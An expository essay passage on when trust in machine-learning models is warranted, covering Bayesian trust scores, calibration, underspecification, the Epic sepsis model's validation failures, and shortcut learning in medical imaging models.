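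Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation behind it. Ideally, only a model that can keep the contract would pass. The test cases must have correct labels and resemble the cases the model will be used on, those cases must not change much over time, and the score must measure what the contract covers. The last condition is hard to meet for a contract such as fairness, which has several formal measures that no model can satisfy all at once. One compares how often different groups receive a favourable decision, and another compares the error rates for each group. A lender has to decide which kind of fairness it is promising before anyone can test for it.

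On this account, interpretability is not a prerequisite for trust, because extrinsic grounds can warrant trust without any view of a model's reasoning. An exception may be systems that no available evaluation can test well enough.

### Trust as a probability

Shen borrows the idea of a contract and treats trustworthiness as a matter of probability. Given a model and a contract, the task is to work out a score, which in slightly simplified symbols is:

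P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

- f is the model, which Shen treats as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input.
- D is the distribution of cases that the contract covers, such as the chest scans a particular hospital will take next year.
- T is a set of "tasks", by which Shen means properties of the model's behaviour that a computer can measure. The hospital might choose the share of cancers the model misses and the share of healthy patients it flags.
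- S is the rule for success, which gives 1 if the model keeps the contract and 0 if it does not. The hospital might count it as success if the model misses at most 5% of cancers and flags at most 10% of healthy patients.
- B is the available evidence about the model's behaviour.

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that the model will succeed on the contract, given the evidence. The probability is subjective, so two people with different evidence can reasonably give the same model different scores. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* notes that the social scientist Diego Gambetta had already described trust between people in a similar way. Critics object that such theories don't distinguish trust from mere reliance. This objection matters little to Shen, who regards AI as a tool and mainly wants to know whether it will work.

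Shen calls each item in B a behaviour certificate, which is a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about how the model behaves. Shen suggests grading certificates on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether it is relevant to the contract and whether people can understand it. A mathematical proof about a model might score highly on the first criterion and poorly on the other two. Developers of early medical models often measured good performance at one hospital and concluded that the model would work at another, although the evidence supported only a conclusion about the first hospital.

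A hospital with plenty of its own labelled scans can run the model on them and estimate directly how well the model meets the contract. Shen recommends doing this whenever possible. A clinic that has not yet opened has no such scans, so it must infer what the model will do from its behaviour elsewhere or from knowledge of how it works. In Shen's framework, an explanation affects trust only through what it implies about the model's behaviour.

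### How much an explanation is worth

An invented example shows how different kinds of evidence change the score. A hospital is considering a diagnostic model that a company trained on another hospital's scans. The buyers worry that the model uses a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Perhaps staff at the first hospital stamped a small letter on scans from the cancer ward, and the model learned to rely on the letter. The buyers put the chance of a shortcut at 30%. Shen recommends a pessimistic starting point because models often learn shortcuts. For simplicity, the example assumes that a sound model will keep the contract and a shortcut model will break it, so Shen's score starts at 70%.

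Of 1,000 such models, 300 would use a shortcut and 700 would be sound. The company first reports a good result on a held-out test. The test scans came from the same hospital as the training scans and have the same letters on them, so shortcut models pass as often as sound ones. If 95% of each group pass, 285 shortcut models and 665 sound ones remain, and the chance of a shortcut is still 30% (285 in 950). On Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, the result could warrant trust in how the model will do on more scans from the first hospital, but not trust that it has no shortcut, because the buyers would probably have seen the same result either way.

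The company then supplies saliency maps as an explanation. They look clean, with every highlighted patch inside the lungs. Suppose explanations look clean for 80% of sound models and 20% of shortcut models. That leaves 560 sound models and 60 shortcut models, so the chance that the model uses a shortcut falls to 60 in 620, or about 10%.

Suppose the buyers had instead tested the model on scans from a new site that doesn't stamp letters on its scans. If 90% of sound models and 10% of shortcut models pass this test, 630 sound models and 30 shortcut models pass. The chance that a passing model uses a shortcut falls to 30 in 660, or about 5%, and Shen's score rises to about 95%.

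The same results follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds of a shortcut start at 3 to 7. A clean explanation is four times as common among sound models as among shortcut models, so it changes the odds to 3 to 28. A pass at the new site is nine times as common among sound models, so on its own it changes the odds to 3 to 63. A pass on the held-out test is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't change the odds. With both a clean explanation and a pass at the new site, the odds would be 3 to 252, a chance of about 1%. This assumes that the two checks err independently. If the same well-hidden shortcuts tend to pass both, the true chance is higher.

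The new site provided better evidence than the explanation only because of the error rates in the example. If just 2% of shortcut models had clean explanations, a clean explanation alone would reduce the chance of a shortcut to about 1%. If 80% of them did, it would be worthless as evidence, however convincing it looked. An explanation is one kind of evidence, and its value depends on how often sound and unsound models each produce clean explanations. Measuring those rates requires testing the explanation method on models already known to be sound or unsound, perhaps after planting shortcuts in some of them.

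A bad result can also be informative. In the example, the chance that the model uses a shortcut would rise from 30% to 63% if the pixels around the stamped letter were highlighted, and to 79% if the model failed at the new site. Shen considers explanations especially useful for finding such limitations. If an analysis shows that a model recognises pictures of chocolate sauce by the spoons in them, people have good reason to expect it to fail when there is no spoon. Even dozens of reassuring findings about a model's reasoning would not be equally strong evidence that it will succeed.

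### Calibration and monitoring

A hospital whose model scores 95% must still decide how closely to supervise it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people who work with automatic equipment, Lee and See describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the equipment can do. Trust that exceeds the equipment's abilities leads to misuse. For example, when the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

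Lee and See also distinguish the resolution of trust from its specificity. A radiologist's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a model that misses 1% of tumours only slightly more than one that misses 30%. A radiologist whose trust is specific might rely on a model for tumours but not for fractures, and rely on it less in the week after a new scanner arrives.

A person can be well calibrated by luck. Someone who is 90% confident in every product from a favourite company has the right level of trust in a model that deserves 90%, but would trust a bad one just as much. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) takes a reliabilist approach, which judges a degree of confidence by the process that produced it. The hospital's 95% confidence would be justified if its way of assessing models generally produced accurate figures.

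Ferrario and Loi equate trust with relying on a system with little or no monitoring. They compare four doctors. The first has used an AI system many times, knows its typical errors, has discussed its logic with the engineers, and now seldom checks it. The second has good reason to think the system is useful but still supervises it to catch obvious mistakes. The third stops checking it because colleagues praised it or the interface is pleasant. The fourth started the job a few days ago, has no opinion of the system yet, and checks everything. The first and third doctors behave alike, but only the first doctor's trust is both justified and warranted.

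Ferrario and Loi draw on computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an opaque algorithm's outputs if the algorithm is reliable. A recent statement of the theory, *Beyond transparency* (2025), defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs in most cases, so a good track record alone is not enough. In this theory, "reliability indicators" support the belief that an algorithm is reliable. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), these can include how groups such as clinicians and nurses come to endorse or dismiss a system.

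Ferrario and Loi doubt that an explanation indicates that the AI itself is reliable. Explaining an algorithm does not make it more accurate, and studying the explanation of a suspicious output is a form of monitoring. Engineers may use explanations to find and fix faults before release, but then tests of the improved model, rather than the explanations, justify the doctor's trust. Ferrario and Loi add that nobody is justified in treating an explainable model as more reliable than an unexplained one that has succeeded in many more cases, and more varied ones.

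Extensive testing can outweigh an explanation, but that does not justify a general doubt about explanations. In the hospital example, an explanation that showed no shortcut, produced by a method with known error rates, lowered the estimated chance of a shortcut from 30% to 10%, so the buyers could reasonably plan less supervision. The explanation was useful even though it was unnecessary, since a test might have achieved the same reduction.

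Ferrario and Loi see a larger role for explanations in a patient's trust in the doctor and the AI as a pair. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the pixels that mattered most were far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist a reason to ignore the output. The patient can trust the pair more because the doctor does not trust the AI completely. Testing whether explanations help doctors catch errors requires experiments rather than surveys of how much doctors trust a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note recent evidence that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

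### Who is trusting

The doctor and the patient hold the AI to different contracts because they have different things to lose. Jacovi and colleagues describe the same difference in lending, where the loan officer risks a default and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate. A model that rejected everyone with even minor credit problems could satisfy the officer and still treat many applicants badly.

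The developer of a diagnostic model needs it to meet its specification at every hospital that buys it. The developer can usually run the model as often as they like and may be able to look inside it, so they have the widest choice of evidence. A radiologist wants to know whether it is safe to leave the unflagged scans until last, given their own hospital's scanners and patients. The radiologist may never see the model's parameters but can compare its flags with their own readings every day.

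A regulator has many contracts to consider. Jacovi and colleagues suggest taking them from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover areas including safety, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls a system's full set of contracts its trustworthiness profile, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) applies this idea to the systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. An inspector can check whether a model keeps these contracts without being vulnerable to it, and so may assess its trustworthiness without trusting it.

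If a regulator includes explainability in the profile, only an explainable model can fully satisfy it. Ferrario and Loi think that using this to argue that explainability contributes to trustworthiness begs the question, since anyone can add a requirement to a contract. The regulator needs a separate reason for the requirement, such as a rejected borrower's interest in knowing what to change before applying again.

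The patient cares about a single scan. Shen observes that each user's trust may concern the cases most like their own, and a patient with badly scarred lungs learns little from a model's average accuracy. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that everyone with a stake in a system, including the public, must properly assess its trustworthiness before accepting its results. This is demanding for patients, who rely almost entirely on evidence collected by others. They could reasonably ask whether anyone has tested the model on people with their condition.

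These differences can lead reasonable people to disagree. In one of Shen's examples, a developer believes that an AI system is accurate and fair, and releases a product that gives it a lot of autonomy. A user who has seen different evidence agrees that the system is accurate but doubts that it is fair. The user would prefer more human control but can't change the product, so decides not to use it. Sharing all the evidence might resolve some such disputes, but people with the same evidence can still disagree about which cases matter and how serious a mistake would be.

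## What an accuracy score leaves out

The shoe detector's 95% score is good evidence of how often it would be right about more pictures from the same stock library. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify this inference. The test pictures must be independent of the model, so the engineers can't have trained on them. They must be separate random draws from the same source as the cases the engineers want to know about, and there must be enough of them. With 1,900 correct answers out of 2,000, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point, so the detector's accuracy on the whole library is very probably between 94% and 96%.

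This calculation works for any model, from a deep neural network to a list of four questions. Someone who will use the detector only on that library, and who considers every mistake equally bad, can rely on the score without understanding the model. But few users are in that position. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that any more ambitious conclusion needs further assumptions, which need their own evidence.

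### Cases from a different source

If the buyer wants to sort phone snapshots, the second condition fails. The range of 94% to 96% is still correct for stock photographs, but testing the detector on 200,000 more of them would only narrow that range, without measuring its accuracy on snapshots.

A model can also cause a distribution shift, because people change their behavior in response to it. Lipton cites American credit scores, which depend partly on the share of available credit a borrower uses. Borrowers can lower that share by periodically requesting a higher limit while spending the same as before, which makes them no more able to repay. A lender who tested a scoring model on old records would be measuring its accuracy on borrowers who had not yet learned to do this.

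Some models fail after the data shifts because they learned a shortcut that worked on their training data. In that case, one would expect every well-trained model to fail in much the same way. But models with the same training data and test score can also fail in different ways, which is harder to anticipate.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Early on, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for an average of D days, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

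Suppose an epidemic model has two adjustable numbers, β (how many people each early case infects per day) and D (how many days a case stays infectious). Take two invented pairs of values, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10, and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so both would fit the first few weeks of data. But each early case leads to three more with the first pair (0.3 × 10) and only 1.4 with the second. At the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected at once in the first forecast and under 5% in the second. A forecaster with only early data would have no reason to prefer either. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than this model, and the training data can leave many of them similarly undetermined.

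D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. The team found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, whose performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

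The problem persists in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) took a speech recognition system built on a language model and trained it further on 460 hours of audiobooks, six times with a different seed each time. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six versions' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. On another collection, the error rate for Black speakers, whom the system served worst, varied by 4.68 points across seeds. A developer who trained the system once could therefore report a large or small gap between groups by chance. Doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it.

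Underspecification also makes it harder to tell which of two methods is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons in medical imaging in which changing the random seed typically moved a score by about one percentage point. A one-point lead was too small to trust however large the test set, because more test images don't reduce the variation between training runs. A lead had to exceed about three points to be safe. A hospital that buys one finished model can avoid this uncertainty by testing that exact model, but it will need to test again whenever the developer retrains it.

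### Uncertainty about a single case

Models with equal scores can also disagree about individual cases. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers had almost identical overall accuracy, but any two of them gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test photographs, on average. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, they disagreed about half the time.

For a job applicant, this means that an equally accurate model might have given the opposite answer. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, consider this arbitrary. They argue that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific people as well as for whole datasets, although these duties do not apply yet. They propose that providers train several models of similar accuracy, measure how much the models'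 predictions conflict for each person, and pass the results to the organisations that use the system. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a related measure, self-consistency, which is how stable a prediction is when the same procedure trains models on different samples of the same size.

An employer could use either measure to send contested applications to a person, without knowing how any of the models works. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. If 20 diagnostic models had all learned from scans with a letter stamped on the cancer cases, they might agree about every patient at a new clinic and all misdiagnose the same ones.

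### Which cases the model gets wrong

If trust means being willing to give up control, as Lipton suggests it might, then it depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a person decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and makes 100 mistakes. Model A gets the same 100 cases wrong. Handing the decisions over to it makes the results no worse, because every answer stays the same. Having the person supervise the model wouldn't improve them either, since the two would never disagree.

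Model B also makes 100 mistakes, but on cases that the person gets right. Both models would score 90% on a held-out test. Replacing the person with Model B would leave the number of mistakes unchanged, although they would affect different people. But the person and Model B disagree on 200 cases, and one of them is right each time, so someone who saw both answers and always picked the right one would avoid every error.

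Real referees make mistakes. If a referee settles a share q of the disagreements correctly, 200 × (1 − q) mistakes remain. A referee who is right three times out of four leaves 50. Tossing a coin leaves 100, no fewer than the person or the model makes alone. Most models will probably fall between A and B. If a model's mistakes were unrelated to the person's, about 10 of them would be on the same cases, and even a perfect referee could not fix those.

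An organisation can find out which kind of model it has, without understanding how the model works, by giving the same labelled cases to its staff and the model and comparing their mistakes. Settling disagreements between them well is harder, because the right answers are not available when the decision has to be made. An explanation might help, as it did for the dermatologist who saw that the important pixels were far from the lesion.

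### The Epic sepsis model

A model that American hospitals use to predict sepsis shows several of these problems. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released the model, which gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

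Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%.

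Accuracy would have been a poor way to judge these alerts. If an alert counts as a prediction of sepsis, the study's figures imply that the model was right about 80% of hospitalisations. A model that never raised an alert would have been right about 93%, because only 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, but it would have been useless. The model caught 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms, so it was better than having no alerts only if the benefit of catching a case outweighed the harm of about seven false alarms. Even this comparison overstates the model's benefit, because doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

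University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The company had therefore measured success at a different task from the one that mattered to hospitals, though Singh did not accuse it of getting its analysis wrong.

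Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. A different threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms but not the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Epic also denied that the model was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company as saying that "the full mathematical formula and model inputs" were available to its customers' administrators.

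Another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), then tested how much the model depended on what clinicians had already done. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* covers 77,582 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to respond, for example by ordering a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was detecting signs that clinicians already thought the patient had sepsis. If so, its apparent accuracy came mostly from warnings that were too late to help.

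By then Epic had replaced the model. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company began work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the critical study came out, and released it in 2022 with an international consensus definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and remained fairly good when they counted only scores from before clinicians responded. But the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a threshold that worked at one hospital could fail at another. At those scores, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. In August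 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

Even the second version performed worse for an important group than its overall score suggests. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, it was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and they were probably easy to rank below the patients who did, which would have raised the overall AUROC.

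### What better tests can repair

Critics of the prerequisite claim can reply that all this calls for better measurement, not interpretability. The Epic model largely supports them. Researchers found its main faults by comparing its scores with patients' records, without needing to look inside it. The original was also a relatively simple model, a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a risk score. Its replacement did better at all four sites, although it combines many decision trees, which generally makes a model harder to follow.

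In *Beyond Explainability*, an essay from Santa Clara University's ethics centre, Hackstadt instead blames the model's "black box nature" for hiding its circular logic. That is hard to reconcile with the model's weighted formula, which hospitals could inspect. They adopted the model anyway. Hackstadt does agree that regulators should put rigorous validation first, ahead of interpretability.

Still, some knowledge of a model helps researchers choose the right test, so measuring a model's behaviour and learning how it works are not always rival activities. The original model's inputs included antibiotics, so anyone who knew this had a reason to ask how it performed before doctors prescribed them. A list of inputs is much less than an understanding of the whole mechanism, and a company could supply such a list for a black box.

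Better tests can fully correct some of these omissions. A hospital can give missed cases and false alarms different weights, though it would have to choose the weights itself even if it had an explanation of the model. It can compare the model's mistakes with its doctors' mistakes. If it knows where it will use the model, it can test the model on a sample from there.

A hospital can test whether a model fails on a subgroup if it has recorded who belongs to that subgroup and has enough cases. Enough cases are hard to collect for rare conditions. If a model is right for 95% of 30 patients, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points, compared with one point for 2,000 patients. A hospital also can't calculate separate results for a group that nobody has thought to distinguish.

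Underspecification can be only partly fixed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific requirements that the standard test doesn't cover. Developers can compare performance across groups, try the model on data that differ in a known way, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. In one stress test, D'Amour and colleagues measured whether a language model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. Models that differed only in their random seeds relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. Developers can run these tests without looking inside the model, but someone has to think of each requirement first. For a single case, comparing the predictions of several models can reveal that a prediction is doubtful, but not if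 every model makes the same mistake.

More testing of the same kind can't correct a flawed definition of a right answer. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients for whom clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their figures leave out any patient whose sepsis went untreated. Reading the model's formula wouldn't reveal these patients either. Finding them would require an independent source of answers, such as doctors reviewing records by hand.

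The hardest gap to fix in an accuracy score is a change in conditions that nobody foresees. In April 2020, within about a month of its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but also that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. No test on earlier patients could have included the new disease. Someone who understood which symptoms raised the score might have predicted a surge of alerts. As it was, nurses noticed the surge within weeks, and the hospital could switch the alerts off. This kind of monitoring can reasonably replace foresight when failures show up quickly and are easy to reverse, but it works much less well when they stay hidden for years, as with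 a missed tumour.

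## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A feature of the input is a reason for a model's output if changing the feature would change the output. This is a thinner sense of "reason" than the one that applies to a doctor, who notices something and takes it as evidence for a diagnosis. Suppose an engineer edits the laces out of a photograph of a shoe, and a shoe detector's answer switches from "shoe" to "no shoe". The laces were then among its reasons. If removing the laces makes no difference but replacing the plain white background with a carpet changes the answer, the detector was relying on the background. Anyone who can run the model can do this test, but they have to think of changing the background.

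A model may get the right answers by relying on either laces or white backgrounds when the test pictures come from the same library, so a held-out score doesn't show which feature it uses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's problems have the same underlying cause: models learn shortcuts, much as a pupil might pass an exam by memorising last year's answers. They point to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, biological and artificial.

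### Why training favours a shortcut

At the invented hospital described earlier, staff stamp a small letter on scans from the cancer ward. In this example, half the patients have cancer, and the mark matches the diagnosis on 95% of scans. A shadow on the lung, the true sign of cancer, matches the diagnosis on 90% of scans at every hospital. The two signs' errors are independent.

Out of 1,000 scans, the mark and the shadow will then disagree on 140. The mark is right on 95 of these and the shadow on 45. Training adjusts the model to match the labels, and a model that follows the mark matches more of them when the two features disagree. When they agree, it makes no difference which one the model follows. The best yes-or-no rule based on these two features is therefore to follow the mark every time, which is right on 95% of scans. A better training program would only find this rule more reliably.

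At a second hospital, staff stamp scans for reasons unrelated to cancer, and the mark matches the diagnosis only half the time. The mark and the shadow now point to different diagnoses on 500 of 1,000 scans, and the shadow is right on 450 of those. The model still follows the mark, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, no better than chance. A model that followed the shadow would have stayed at 90%, but buyers who compared the two on the first hospital's held-out scans would have chosen the one that used the mark. This differs from underspecification, where held-out scores can't separate the models, because here the scores favor the model that does worse at the second hospital.

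Real models usually depend on many features, so their accuracy tends to fall less. In the published cases, the wrong reasons come mainly from treatment that changed the patients' outcomes, traces of where the data came from, and records that reflect unequal treatment of people.

### When treatment changes the outcome

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s effort to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Researchers at several institutions compared prediction methods, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

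Their doubts began with a different model, which learned readable rules. One rule assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

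Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if a hospital sent them home, but the hospital treats them in intensive care, where 5% die. Among other patients, 11% die. The records contain only the 5% and 11% death rates, so a model that fits them well will rate asthmatic patients as the safer group. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would send them home, where 20% would die. Testing the model on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in that data also received intensive care.

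The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned this pattern from the same data, but nobody looked for it inside the network. The 2015 paper says "certainly", while a later talk, Caruana's *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), says "probably". The inference is reasonable, but it remains unconfirmed, even though this is the most famous example of a black box with a dangerous flaw.

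The logistic regression that the researchers chose instead had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct it by changing a single weight. They could have repaired the network too, for example by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers rejected the network because they feared it had learned other patterns that nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt, aggressive care, and the network had learned that they were safe to send home. The network was more accurate than the rules, so it might well have picked up patterns that the rules had missed.

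Caruana and colleagues later found some support for this fear. They used a new kind of readable model that adds up separate scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and doctors can view each score as a graph. They trained it on 9,847 patients from the original study and tested it on another 4,352. The model had learned the asthma pattern. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, patterns the original study had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 for logistic regression, so a readable model didn't have to be less accurate on this task.

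The graphs also showed jumps in predicted risk at ages 67 and 86, but not what caused them. Caruana and colleagues thought the first might be related to retirement and the second to doctors treating the very old differently, though the second might also have been an artefact of the model. Reading a model shows what its output depends on, but it takes medical knowledge, and sometimes new data, to decide whether that dependence is a mistake.

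People discovered the asthma pattern by looking inside a different model from the network they were worried about. Testing the network at another hospital would probably have missed the pattern, since doctors there would also have rushed asthmatic patients into intensive care. But someone could have found it without looking inside the network, by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and watching the predicted risk fall. Each record had only 46 features, so a program could have tried every feature and all 1,035 pairs. The case is therefore good evidence that people should find out what a model depends on, but weaker evidence that they must understand its mechanism to do so.

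### Traces of where an image came from

Checking features one by one is much harder with images, because a photograph or an X-ray has no list of named features. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana estimate is rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but even the top of its likely range was 0.885.

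Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%). A rule that ignored the image and rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two sources. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

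The pneumonia network's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that it relied on the hospital to predict disease. To get better evidence, Zech and colleagues put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and controlled how common pneumonia was at each. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had it, the AUROC was almost the same on held-out X-rays (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). When they linked the disease more closely to the hospital, by raising the rate at Mount Sinai to 9.9% and cutting it to 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on held-out X-rays but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

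The researchers found the problem by testing elsewhere, but there were already signs of it in the results from the first two hospitals. When they tested the original network on each hospital's X-rays separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Knowing which hospital a patient is in helps to rank patients from a mixed group, but not patients who are all in the same hospital.

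Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the danger. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one type stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

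Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Their developers often took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections was a perfect clue to the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, with positive images mostly from figures in scientific publications and negative ones from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models did no better, and networks trained on the Spanish X-rays did equally badly on the original dataset, even though the Spanish X-rays all came from a single region.

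DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find out what the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left-and-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. The team then trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added and removed markers.

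These findings suggested what to test. The team cut the marker out of a positive X-ray and swapped it with the marker from a negative one. The negative X-ray's predicted odds of COVID-19 went up and the positive one's went down, by more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's collarbone region towards the top of the image also raised the odds, apparently because patients in the two collections had sat or stood differently. So testing elsewhere showed that something was wrong, the explanation methods suggested what it was, and changing the images confirmed it. An observant radiologist might have suspected the markers without a saliency map. The collarbones would have been much harder to guess. (In the well-known study of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, researchers had planted the shortcut themselves.)

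DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be "a prerequisite to clinical deployment". Their best argument is that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray had passed through the body from the front or the back, in both collections. If more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere, a network can gain accuracy everywhere by recognising men, and a test at another hospital will not expose this shortcut. But they settled what the networks relied on by changing the input, which anyone could do with a black box. The paper shows that testing elsewhere is not enough, but it does not show that explanations are indispensable.

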